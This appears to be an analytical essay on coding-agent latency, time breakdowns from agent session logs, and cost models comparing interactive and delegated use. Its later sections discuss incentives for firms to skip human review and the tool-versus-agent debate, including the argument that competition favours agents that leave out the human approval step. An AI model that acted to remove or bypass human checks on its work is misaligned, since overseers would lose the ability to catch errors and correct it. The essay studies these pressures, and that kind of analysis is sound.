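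Pan and colleagues, who set Cognition's five-second target, estimate that the probability of breaking a user's flow "geometrically increases 10%" with every second of waiting. One way to read this is as a constant risk: in each second, a person who is still concentrating has a 10% chance of losing it. The chance of having lost it after *t* seconds is then

*P* = 1 − 0.9^*t*

This gives about 41% after 5 seconds and 88% after 20. On this reading, a tool that just met the company's target would still break people's concentration about two times in five. The sentence could also mean that the probability grows by a tenth of its value each second, but the post doesn't give the starting value needed to calculate it.

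Cognition, which sells fast tools, published no data for the estimate. It has since measured how long its own staff stayed with a bug-finding tool before switching away, according to *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026). The company used the resulting curve to train a model to finish sooner, but did not publish the curve.

The compar:IA results don't suggest such a steep decline. If 10% of the people still concentrating lost concentration each second, 65% would have lost it after 10 seconds and 99% after 40, yet visitors were about equally likely to ask another question across that range. This doesn't refute the steep decline, because asking a follow-up question takes much less concentration than fixing a difficult bug. The interviews by Pu and colleagues support the idea that a valley exists, but 12 people's recollections can't show where it starts and ends.

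Pan and colleagues want to escape the valley by making agents faster, which favours interactive use. *Bridging the semi-async valley of death* argues that some work can't be made fast enough, since checking a large project for type errors may take 30 seconds and running its tests may take minutes. Its solution, which favours delegation, is to move such work to a remote machine, where the agent can carry on after the developer closes the laptop.

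### Which waits are worth shortening

A rough calculation shows how the length of the original wait matters. Suppose Cognition's 10% figure is right and someone who loses concentration needs a minute to regain it. Suppose also people can spend waits of two minutes or more on other useful work, but get nothing done in shorter ones.

| Wait | Chance of losing the thread | Average working time lost |
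|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 27% | 19 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 96% | 87 seconds |
| 2 minutes | nearly 100% | 60 seconds |
| 10 minutes | nearly 100% | 60 seconds |

Cutting the wait from thirty seconds to three saves 68 seconds of working time, although the wait itself shrinks by only 27. Over twenty rounds, the working time lost falls from 29 minutes to about six, so someone could easily decide to keep working interactively. A person whose wait drops from ten minutes to two saves no working time, because they were doing something else anyway. They do get the result eight minutes sooner, which matters if the job is urgent or the next step depends on it.

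The first of these conclusions is the less certain one. If people can concentrate through a 30-second wait, cutting it to three seconds saves only the 27 seconds. Tan and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they compared 20-second waits with 2-second waits and found no change in behaviour. But their participants sent only five or six prompts across all three tasks, far fewer than people send in a long debugging session, where each answer leads to the next question.

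The same speed-up can therefore help one user and annoy another. Ultrafast speeds up GPT-6 Astra by up to eight times. If writing text took up the whole wait, an eightfold speed-up would cut a 24-second answer to three seconds, short enough for most people to stay with the task. It would also cut a ten-minute run to 75 seconds, and a programmer who used to do other work during the run might now sit and watch it.

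## How much of a job's duration is spent waiting for the model?

A model that runs ten times as fast makes a job ten times shorter only if the whole job is spent waiting for the model. Coding agents also run tests and search files, and their users read, think and take breaks. The best record of how the time divides is *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected the logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026.

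These logs come from everyday work, which benchmarks don't capture. But the developers are from the researchers' own circle around a computer systems lab at the University of Washington, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the lab's projects and habits may bias the data. Web developers, for example, may spend less time running long experiments.

### Where the time goes

A session is one continuous conversation with the agent and can contain many turns, which TraceLab calls requests. Zhu and colleagues used the timestamps in the logs to divide the time between the person, the model and the tools:

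| | Average duration | Person | Model | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 4.3 minutes | – | 41.0% | 59.8% |
| Session, counting at most one hour of each pause | 1.8 hours | 64.3% | 14.5% | 21.2% |
| Whole session | 8.2 hours | 92.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Some shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the model and the tools sometimes run at the same time.

The person's 92% includes every gap before their next message, even nights and weekends, so it does not measure working time. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now covers a larger set of 8,058 sessions, in which the median gap was about 86 seconds but the longest was about 31 days. Gaps of more than an hour made up roughly 90% of the person's total time. The version with capped pauses is a better guide, although it still counts up to an hour of each break, such as lunch, as part of the job.

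Some of the time attributed to tools is spent waiting for people. SyFI TraceLab reports that, in the larger dataset, tools took 61.0% of the time in turns and the model took 37.7%. Of about 3,089 hours of tool time, 664 went to the tool Claude Code uses to ask the user questions, and 239 to the tool it uses to present plans for approval. The approvals averaged 21 minutes each, so the agent was almost certainly waiting for a person. Excluding these two tools raises the model's share of turn time to about 46%. The remaining tool time may also include waits for permission. For Codex, 18.6% of the time between a tool call and its result fell outside the tool's own running time, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals explain the longest of these delays.

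The averages also don't represent a typical turn well. The median turn lasted 38 seconds. Median model time per turn was 28.8 seconds and median tool time was 0.3 seconds, so in about half of all turns the person waited almost entirely for the model. A few slow calls raise the average tool time, since calls of more than a minute made up about 4% of tool calls but took 85% of all tool time.

### Amdahl's law

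Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a process. If the model accounts for a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, the total time falls to this fraction of the original:

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

The first term, 1 − *s*, is the time spent on everything the model doesn't do, which takes as long as before. The total therefore can't fall below 1 − *s*, even with an infinitely fast model.

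For TraceLab's average turn, *s* is 0.41. If the model becomes ten times faster, the turn's duration falls to 0.59 + 0.041 = 0.631 of the original, or from 4.3 minutes to 2.7. An instant model would only cut it to 2.5 minutes.

For a whole session, *s* is 0.033, so the total falls to 0.967 + 0.0033 = 0.970, a reduction of 3%. With pauses capped at an hour, the reduction is 13%. Either way the person saves about 14 minutes, because the average session contains only 16 minutes of model time.

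Short turns shrink by a much larger proportion. A turn with the median 28.8 seconds of model time and 0.3 seconds of tool time would fall from 29.1 seconds to 3.2, an 89% cut. Someone might well sit through a turn like that. The average turn would save more time, about a minute and a half, but would still last long enough for the person to go and do something else.

These calculations hold the model's price and behaviour fixed to isolate the effect of speed, but they overstate the benefit of faster output because model time includes the delay before the first token. Zhu and colleagues put this delay at about 3.1 seconds per call for Codex, or roughly a quarter of model time. If the model writes ten times faster but the delay stays the same, model time falls to 0.25 + 0.075 = 32.5% of what it was, which makes the model about three times faster overall. If Claude has a similar delay, the average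 turn gets 28% shorter instead of 37%.

The law also assumes that nothing else changes. People may respond sooner when the computer does, as IBM's programmers did. A faster model may also do more instead of finishing earlier. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate agents, gave several models a fixed amount of time per task. In the longer runs, the smallest and fastest of three Qwen models, a family of open models, took a median of 36 steps, while the two larger ones took 24. This result gives some reason to doubt that agents will turn all their extra speed into shorter waits, though the three models also differ in capability.

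### Tests, searches and round trips

Shell commands, which the agent enters on the computer's command line to run programs, took 56.6% of tool time in the larger dataset. In a follow-up, *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), Python accounted for 3.7% of the programs Claude ran but more than half of the running time. For Codex, the figures were 10.0% and 35.7%. The running times are a rough guide because they cover only commands that launch a single program, which excludes about 85% of Claude's commands.

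Tests often account for much of the time a coding agent spends running shell commands. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (*AgentCgroup*, 2026) timed 144 runs of Claude Code on software engineering tasks. Tests took 73% of shell command time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45% with GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model. In most runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row.

Each of these runs used a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the project. Preparing the container and starting the agent took 31–48% of the total time, compared with 40–45% for the model and 13–24% for the tools. A developer working in an environment that is already open avoids most of this delay, but a service that starts a fresh machine for every delegated job may not.

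A faster processor shortens an agent's job by less than its clock speed suggests. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the speed of a processor's main cores from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made the agent's work on the processor only 1.15 times faster with one agent running, and 1.34 times faster with eight. By Amdahl's law, the one-agent result implies that only about a quarter of the processor time depended on core speed.

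Searching for files is slow for a different reason. An ordinary agent can take 10 to 20 rounds, and in each one the model has to write a search request, wait for the result to come back over the network and read it before choosing the next search. The search programs usually finish within tens of milliseconds, and the agents' dedicated tools for reading and searching files took less than 1% of tool time in SyFI TraceLab. Yet Pan and colleagues report that Cognition's agents often spent over 60% of their first turn finding the relevant code.

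Cognition trained its SWE-grep models to make up to eight searches at once. In the checkout example, such a model could look for the tax calculation, the discount rules and the existing tests in the same round instead of one after another. The model gets at most four rounds and returns its answer in the last. Pan and colleagues found that increasing the parallel searches from four to eight cut the number of rounds from six to four without making the results worse. If a round takes two seconds, four rounds take eight seconds, compared with thirty seconds for fifteen rounds.

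Cognition's SWE-grep models find code in about a tenth of the time leading coding models take. Parallel search explains only part of the speedup, because Cognition also made the search tools faster and ran the models on Cerebras chips at 650 to 2,800 tokens per second. If search takes 60% of a turn and becomes ten times faster, the turn gets 54% shorter.

The provider's servers also have to check and prepare each request to a model. Yu and Nathan (2026) describe in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* how this work became a bottleneck at OpenAI when output speed rose from about 65 tokens per second to nearly 1,000. If this overhead takes one second, that increase in speed would raise its share of the time for TraceLab's median model call, which produces 214 tokens, from 23% to 82%.

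OpenAI's servers used to reprocess the whole conversation at every call. Engineers kept a connection open and stored the earlier work, so the servers mostly processed new material. Yu and Nathan report that this and other changes made agent loops 40% faster from start to finish. The model's output speed stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from the software around it.

Cognition had the same problem with a coding model that ran at up to 950 tokens per second. According to the company's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025), "When a model runs 10x faster, everything else becomes a bottleneck." Cognition rewrote the software that runs commands and checks code for common mistakes, which saved up to two seconds per step. Slower models in the same product benefited too. Fast models can give companies a reason to speed up tools they had left alone, but a customer's 20-minute test suite is harder to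 speed up.

### Other jobs divide differently

On short programming exercises, the model can take nearly all the time. *JS$^2$* (2026), a paper on serving agents efficiently, reports that the model took 99.87% of the time on one set of exercises, where running the finished code takes almost no time. On questions that required web searches, the model took 60–72%. *SPORK* (2026) reports that tools took 16% of the time on tasks with company databases, 19% on general assistant tasks and 37% on difficult web research. In the web research, the median tool call took 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

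The harness doesn't determine how time is split between the model and its tools either. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran open models inside Claude Code, one of the two harnesses in TraceLab. On general assistant tasks, tools took at most 28.7% of the time, about half their share of TraceLab's turns. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tools took 54–73% of the time for every model, including Claude Sonnet 5. The split depends on how fast the model is, how long its programs run and how researchers count start-up time, so no single share applies to agents in general.

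An agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard spends most of its time waiting for the model. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two such agents on 39 tasks. Model calls to plan and judge actions took roughly 76–96% of the time, while taking screenshots and carrying out the actions took about 1–3%. One agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job that should take a person less than 30 seconds. If the model accounted for 95% of those 12 minutes, making it ten times faster would cut the total to about 1.7 minutes.

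Generating text faster wouldn't achieve that on its own, because most of the time in these model calls went on processing long prompts, which included the history of all previous steps. More capable agents could also shorten the job, since even the best took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The timed agents used GPT-4.1 and o3, now old models, so their times are a poor guide to how long the same tasks take today.

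Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, come close to directly testing Amdahl's law. They ran the same agents on two computers, one with a much faster graphics chip for the model. On the slower machine, a coding agent spent 25% of its time running code on one benchmark and 38% on another. On the faster machine, that share was as much as 65%. The two machines also had different main processors, so the graphics chip may not explain the whole change. When the software had to search a large collection of documents, retrieval took over 80% of the time on both machines, so a faster model could save little time.

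The same shift would happen in TraceLab. If the model became ten times faster and nothing else changed, its share of the average turn would fall from 41% to about 6%, and tools would take nearly all the rest. In a session with capped pauses, the person's share of the time would rise from 64% to 74%.

The arguments for interactive and delegated use both start from this shift, and some people use Amdahl's law to argue for removing the person altogether. Slow tools complicate the case for interactive use. If the tests for the checkout fix take ten minutes, the programmer has to wait ten minutes however fast the model is.

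## When does it pay to hand over a whole task?

A programmer who stays with a task spends time on every check and every wait. One who hands it over spends time briefing the agent and reviewing the final result, and that time is wasted if the attempt fails. Price, speed and capability affect these two ways of working differently, and a simple model can separate their effects. The model here is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

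### A simple cost model

The cost of doing a job interactively is the person's time over all the rounds, plus the tokens:

interactive cost = wage × steps × (review + wait) + tokens

A delegated job has to start again if the result is wrong, so the average cost of a finished job is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate:

delegated cost = (wage × (briefing + final review) + tokens) / success rate

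Suppose the programmer costs $90 an hour, or $1.50 a minute, and the job takes 20 steps with 30 seconds of review each. Tokens cost $1 for interactive use and $4 for a delegated run, since an unattended agent reads and writes more. At the start, waits last 45 seconds, and delegation takes 15 minutes of human time and succeeds 80% of the time. Each row of the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it:

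| What changes | Interactive | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $38.50 | $33.13 |
| Speed: waits fall to 5 seconds | $18.50 | $33.13 |
| Capability: delegation takes 10 minutes and succeeds 95% of the time | $18.50 | $20.00 |
| Price: tokens cost a tenth as much | $17.60 | $16.21 |

At the starting point, twenty rounds of 75 seconds take 25 minutes. That costs $37.50 in human time and $1 in tokens, or $38.50 in total. A delegated attempt costs $22.50 in human time and $4 in tokens, and dividing that $26.50 total by 0.8 gives $33.13. The two methods cost the same when each wait lasts about 34 seconds.

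Faster inference helps only interactive use here, because a programmer who delegates the task does something else while the agent runs. For interactive use, it can be worth paying double for tokens. If that cuts the waits from 45 seconds to 18, about the best Anthropic's fast mode offers, the interactive cost falls from $38.50 to $26.

Cheaper tokens mostly help delegation, which uses more of them. But with 5-second waits, cheaper tokens alone would leave delegation at $28.63, well above interactive use. With the better agent alone, delegation would still cost more, at $20.00 against $18.50 for interactive use. Delegation costs less in the last row only because it combines cheaper tokens with the better agent.

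Small changes in the assumptions would erase delegation's cost advantage. A wait of about two seconds would make the costs equal again. In the table, only delegation benefits from the more capable model, though such a model would probably help interactive users too. If it let them finish in 18 steps instead of 20, interactive use would cost $15.84, making it cheaper than delegation.

By the last row, human time makes up 97% of the delegated cost, so cheaper tokens would save almost nothing. If tokens were free and there were no waits, the interactive job would take ten minutes of review, and the delegated one would take ten minutes divided by 0.95, or about ten and a half. Once waits are short and tokens are cheap, the cheaper method is the one that needs less human attention per finished task.

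Faster output doesn't shorten review, because models already write faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens per second for coding agents and about 5.3 for an adult reading English non-fiction. At that reading speed, the 30-second review in the example covers about 160 tokens, or a short paragraph.

### What the person does while the agent works

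The two formulas treat waiting differently. Interactive cost includes every second of it, and delegated cost includes none. Both are extreme assumptions.

Under the starting assumptions, working interactively costs the same as handing over the whole task if the user does useful work for a quarter of each 45-second wait. That may be hard, since people who switch to something else need time to refocus when they return. If they lose ten seconds each time, the job costs another $5.

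Speed also helps delegation when the programmer has no other work to do during the run. If the agent runs for half an hour while the programmer waits, each attempt takes 45 minutes of paid time and a finished job costs $89.38. If the run takes three minutes, the cost falls to $38.75.

The obvious way to fill the time is to run more agents. Robotics researchers have a measure for this called fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep usefully busy at once. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined it as

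fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

Interaction effort is roughly the time a person spends on one robot before it can carry on alone, and neglect time is how long it then works acceptably without attention. If a coding agent needs 15 minutes of briefing and review and then runs for 30 minutes, fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage, is (15 + 30) / 15 = 3. The programmer spends those 30 minutes on the other two agents, and by then the first has finished.

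A programmer who is always busy in this way completes four attempts an hour, however long the agents run. If the runs take 15 minutes instead of 30, fan-out falls to two, but the programmer still completes four attempts an hour. If instead the human effort per attempt falls from 15 minutes to 10, the programmer completes six. Olsen and Goodrich similarly point out that slowing a robot down lets its operator neglect it for longer but doesn't get it to its target any sooner.

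They also expect results in practice to fall short of the formula. Interaction effort rises with fan-out because the operator has to remember what each robot is doing. Sometimes there isn't enough separate work for all the robots, or they get in each other's way, as coding agents do when they edit the same file. If managing three agents raises the human time per attempt from 15 minutes to 20, a delegated job at the starting point costs $42.50, more than the interactive one.

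Interaction effort is also hard to observe, since most of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead calculate it from measurements of how long robots stay active and how many a person can run.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly run several coding agents. Eight reported running three at once, the most common number. They typically started another agent because they were waiting for one to finish, so slow agents seem to encourage parallel work. One person who ran five or six was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", which suggests they had reached their limit.

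The researchers then built a tool to make several agents easier to supervise. It helps the user divide up the work, keeps a log of each session and shows which agents need attention. In a test with 16 people, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and participants completed 63% more tickets (small coding tasks) per minute. The gain came from the software around the agents, not from a cheaper, faster or more capable model. But participants didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tasks were also short, so the study doesn't establish that people can supervise more agents well for a whole day.

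### Why longer jobs are harder to hand over

The cost model uses a fixed success rate, but agents fail more often on longer jobs. The best-known data come from METR, a research group that tests AI models. It compared agents' success on 170 tasks, mostly in software, with the time people needed for them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

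Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant failure rate explains these data well. For every minute of human work in the task, the agent has the same chance of failing, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. With a task of length *t* and a 50% horizon of *h*,

success rate = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's success rate, so 80% becomes 64%. This formula implies that agents can be highly reliable only on short tasks. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third that long, and 99% of the time on tasks a seventieth that long. An agent with a seven-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of six minutes or less. Ord suggests that a long task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed,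 and that agents are bad at recovering from early mistakes.

METR's figures fit a constant failure rate only roughly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which presented the data, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant rate would make them about three times shorter.

Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve:

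success rate = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

The difference matters a great deal for the cost of long jobs. This table takes the job from the starting point of the cost model and lengthens it, with human time and tokens growing in proportion. The success rates are in brackets:

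| Length of job | Interactive | Delegated, constant failure rate | Delegated, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $38.50 | $33.13 (80%) | $33.13 (80%) |
| 2 times | $77 | $83 (64%) | $74 (71%) |
| 4 times | $154 | $259 (41%) | $177 (60%) |
| 8 times | $308 | $1,264 (17%) | $461 (46%) |

On either assumption, interactive use is cheaper for the longest jobs, even if tokens are free. With a constant failure rate, the longest job would still cost $1,073 in human time if delegated and $300 if done interactively. But the result depends heavily on how much human time is needed. If briefing and review took 15 minutes regardless of job length, then even with a constant failure rate, delegation would be cheaper at two and four times the original length and only slightly more expensive at eight times ($325 against $308).

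Nobody can yet tell from the data how long a job an agent can handle when one failure in a hundred is too many. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates of the 99% horizon that differ 20-fold.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, disputes whether the data show a falling failure rate. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks are easy, with a 95% chance that the agent gets through each hour without failing, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. The average success rate is 67.5% for one-hour tasks and 53% for two-hour tasks, which is higher than the 46% predicted by squaring 67.5%. The failure rate seems to fall because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks still running are mostly easy. Zhao proves that the curves METR and Hamilton fitted are consistent even with a failure rate that rises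 during each task.

Zhao also tested whether the same steps get harder inside a longer job. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only 573 when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. Most of Qwen3-8B's drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

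Arithmetic chains are very different from software projects, and both models are far weaker than the best current ones. But if larger agents behave the same way, breaking a job into shorter pieces would make each piece more reliable. That favours interactive use, which already breaks jobs up, though a harness could also do this without a person.

Another problem with the cost model is that it assumes every retry has the same chance of success. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. So if one attempt fails, the next will probably fail too. The programmer can limit the extra cost by switching to interactive work after one failure. At the starting point, where a fifth of delegated jobs fail, this costs $34.20 on average,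 only about a dollar more than the formula gives.

Token costs may also grow faster than the length of the task. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used a METR chart of performance against spending to estimate what agents cost per hour of equivalent human work. At their most economical, they ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. At the limit of its abilities, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs rise as agents take on longer tasks.

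These estimates are probably too high for ordinary jobs. The spending limit in the chart has to cover the longest tasks an agent completes, but Ord divides it by the much shorter 50% horizon. He also warns that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates. All these models are now old, and the price of any given capability has since fallen steeply. His evidence is still a reason not to assume that a job ten times as long needs only ten times as many tokens.

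### How often to check

People can also let an agent do several steps, check the result and continue. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper on the cost of running agents, gives a formula for this. An agent takes *n* steps, each with an error probability of *e*, and someone checks after every *k* steps. If a check finds an error, the agent repeats everything since the last check. When a check costs *c* times as much as a step, the expected cost, measured in steps, is

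(*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *c*) / (1 − *e*)^*k*

There are *n*/*k* segments, each with *k* steps and one check, and the last term accounts for repeated attempts. In the cost model, a step uses 5 cents' worth of tokens and a 30-second review costs 75 cents, so *c* is 15. Ignoring waits, the 20-step job then costs:

| Check after every | 2% errors per step | 5% errors per step | 10% errors per step |
|---|---|---|---|
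| 1 step | $16.33 | $16.84 | $17.78 |
| 5 steps | $4.43 | $5.17 | $6.77 |
| 10 steps | $3.06 | $4.18 | $7.17 |
| 20 steps | $2.62 | $4.88 | $14.39 |

A person should check a more reliable agent less often. With a 2% error rate, checking once at the end costs the least, but at 10% it costs more than twice as much as checking every five steps.

But the formula assumes that a check takes the same time however much work it covers. If reviewing 20 steps takes 20 times as long as reviewing one, checking after every step always takes the least time overall, since waiting saves no review time and puts more work at risk. So the case for delegation depends on whether people can review a large piece of work faster than they could review its parts separately. They often can if the result is easy to test. The programmer can check that a few discounted orders have the right tax without reading every command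 the agent ran. Someone who has to read every changed line saves much less time.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, based a similar model on how people deal with errors. They watched eight people use commercial agents for jobs such as booking travel and editing images. When the final result was wrong, participants usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the mistake, then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. A late check therefore takes more work than the formula above allows for, because the person has to find the error as well as notice it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, though one said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

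The model by Zhou and colleagues calculates which checkpoints minimise the person's total time, given how reliable each step is and how long it takes to confirm, inspect and redo the work. In one five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85–90% chance on each of the others. Someone who has confirmed the first step should check again after the second, after the third and at the end. In an experiment with 48 people, checking at the recommended points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking once at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. The agent was a simulation with fixed speed and accuracy, so the experiment isolates the effect of when people check. The agent's errors were planted, based on real agent failures, and the saving would presumably be smaller with an agent that rarely fails.

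Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to whole jobs in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They model production as a series of steps that a firm can give to people or AI. When AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last one, and the AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. The expected human time is the time to prompt the AI and check its output once, divided by the probability that every step succeeds. This formula has the same form as the delegated cost above, but leaves out the cost of tokens.

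In the model, it can be sensible to give AI a step that it does badly. The paper has an example with three consecutive steps:

| Step | Time to do by hand | Time to prompt and check AI | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Hard for AI | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Easy for AI | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the slow step, since the AI would need 25 / 0.95 = 26.3 units of time. The person should also do the hard step and leave only the easy one to the AI, for a total of 35.4 units. But if the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the final result, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 units. The AI completes the whole chain correctly only about a quarter of the time, but four quick checks still take less time than doing the slow step by hand.

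Steps that AI performs reliably are therefore worth more when they are next to each other. The model also implies that AI can improve for a while with little effect, then suddenly have a large effect once it becomes worthwhile to hand over a longer chain of steps. Demirer and colleagues found some support for the model in data on occupations and business processes, where AI was more likely to perform a step if it also performed the neighbouring ones.

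The model by Demirer and colleagues isolates capability by leaving out the time spent waiting for the AI and treating each use as free, as it is for a customer with a flat subscription. Four attempts at a long chain could take a lot of tokens and time, so falling prices and rising speed bring reality closer to the model. In the model, checking a chain of three steps also takes the same time as checking one step. Demirer and colleagues say that adding some checking time for each step would leave the mechanism intact, provided that the added time was less than the step would need if checked on its own. That condition is easier to meet when a test covers the whole chain than when a person has to read all of it.

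### Who pays for mistakes

The comparison so far assumes that the person recognises every bad result. In practice some get through, and one expensive mistake can outweigh many small savings. In the last row of the cost model, delegation is $1.39 cheaper per job than interactive use. If an undetected error costs $500 to fix, that saving disappears once delegation lets through one more error per 360 jobs than interactive use does.

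A result can also match the briefing and still be wrong, because people often discover what they want only as the work goes on. In the checkout example, the programmer might not have considered whether a gift voucher counts as a discount. Someone working interactively can settle this in a few seconds when it comes up, but someone who delegated may not find out until the final review and then need another run. If this happened in 9% of jobs, the extra runs would wipe out delegation's advantage in the last row. An agent that stops to ask would avoid most of this loss, as long as it recognises the ambiguity.

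Cheap tokens can make review easier by making automatic checks affordable. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, describes developers who have one agent review another's code and send it back until no problems remain. Others use hooks, small programs that run a check every time without relying on the model to start it. These checks should remove the obvious mistakes before a person looks at the work. If an automatic review costs $2 in tokens and saves three minutes of a $90-an-hour programmer's time, the time saved is worth $4.50. At a tenth of the token price, the review costs 20 cents, so reviews that save much less time are also worth running. Falling prices can therefore reduce the time people spend on delegated tasks, which the simple cost model holds fixed.

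Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, doubt that this will be enough. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a result is right. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show. Experienced people can judge a result sooner, which lowers the cost of judging it, but they also earn more. An expert who works three times as fast for twice the wage cuts that cost by a third, but at four times the wage the same expert raises it by a third.

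Catalini and colleagues use this to explain why AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They predict a widening gap between what agents can do and what people can practically check. They consider it risky to close the gap by having AI check AI, because similar models may miss the same errors.

The prediction is less certain than the formula makes it look. The theory counts any check a computer can do, such as a software test, as work AI can automate, so by definition only the hardest checks are left for people. How much checking that leaves, and whether it grows, depends on how fast tests and other tools improve, which the theory doesn't determine.

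Their argument about incentives holds even if the gap doesn't widen. In the last row of the cost model, if seven of the ten human minutes go on the final review, skipping it cuts the cost of a job from $16.21 to $4.90 but leaves 5% of the fixes bad. This saves the firm money if a bad fix costs it less than about $226. If a bad fix does $400 of damage and customers bear half of it, the firm's own cost without review is $14.90 per job, so it still saves money by skipping the review. But the total cost, including what customers lose, rises to $24.90.

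## Does competition favour agents that act without a person?

A firm that saves money by skipping review can charge less than a rival that still pays people to check. The rival then has to skip review too, or persuade customers that checked work is worth the higher price. People who worried about advanced AI were arguing about this sort of pressure long before coding agents existed, in debates over whether an AI should only recommend actions or also carry them out.

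### Tools that advise, agents that act

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made an influential case for AI that only advises. Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend donations to the institute, which hoped to build a superintelligent AI with safe goals. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected advisory AI, which he considered safer and which already existed in products like Google Maps.

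Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky called this a tool. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then shows the calculation to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action and leave out the action, so he expected even very capable AI to work as a tool by default.

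Tool AI in this sense is different from interactive use. A coding agent that edits files and runs commands itself while a programmer watches is still an agent by Karnofsky's definition. An AI that reads contracts overnight, unsupervised, and leaves a report is a tool. But with both a tool AI and an agent that must ask before each step, a person decides before anything important happens.

Karnofsky addressed the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents. He thus accepted that competition creates pressure to build agents. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread that reprints the argument, one commenter predicted that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long",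 citing driverless cars, autopilots and trading algorithms.

In the same thread, Karnofsky suggests that a tool could gain some independence if people stopped reviewing particular steps of its data collection once experience had shown that it handled them properly. Claude Code users do something similar when they stop approving each action as they gain experience.

Karnofsky had also guessed that the difference between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts seemed worried about the technology. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recounts giving up that guess after getting to know the field. His change of mind was about what experts thought, so it doesn't settle whether tools are safer.

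### The person as the slow step

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, answered that agents would win for two reasons: they do away with the slow human step, and acting makes an AI more capable. Gwern is a pseudonymous independent researcher who published the essay in 2016 and has revised it since. The first reason rests on four premises:

1. A person who approves each action takes time, and that time doesn't shrink as the AI improves.
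2. A competitor can leave the person out.
3. Buyers reward the faster or cheaper process.
4. The results without the person are not much worse.

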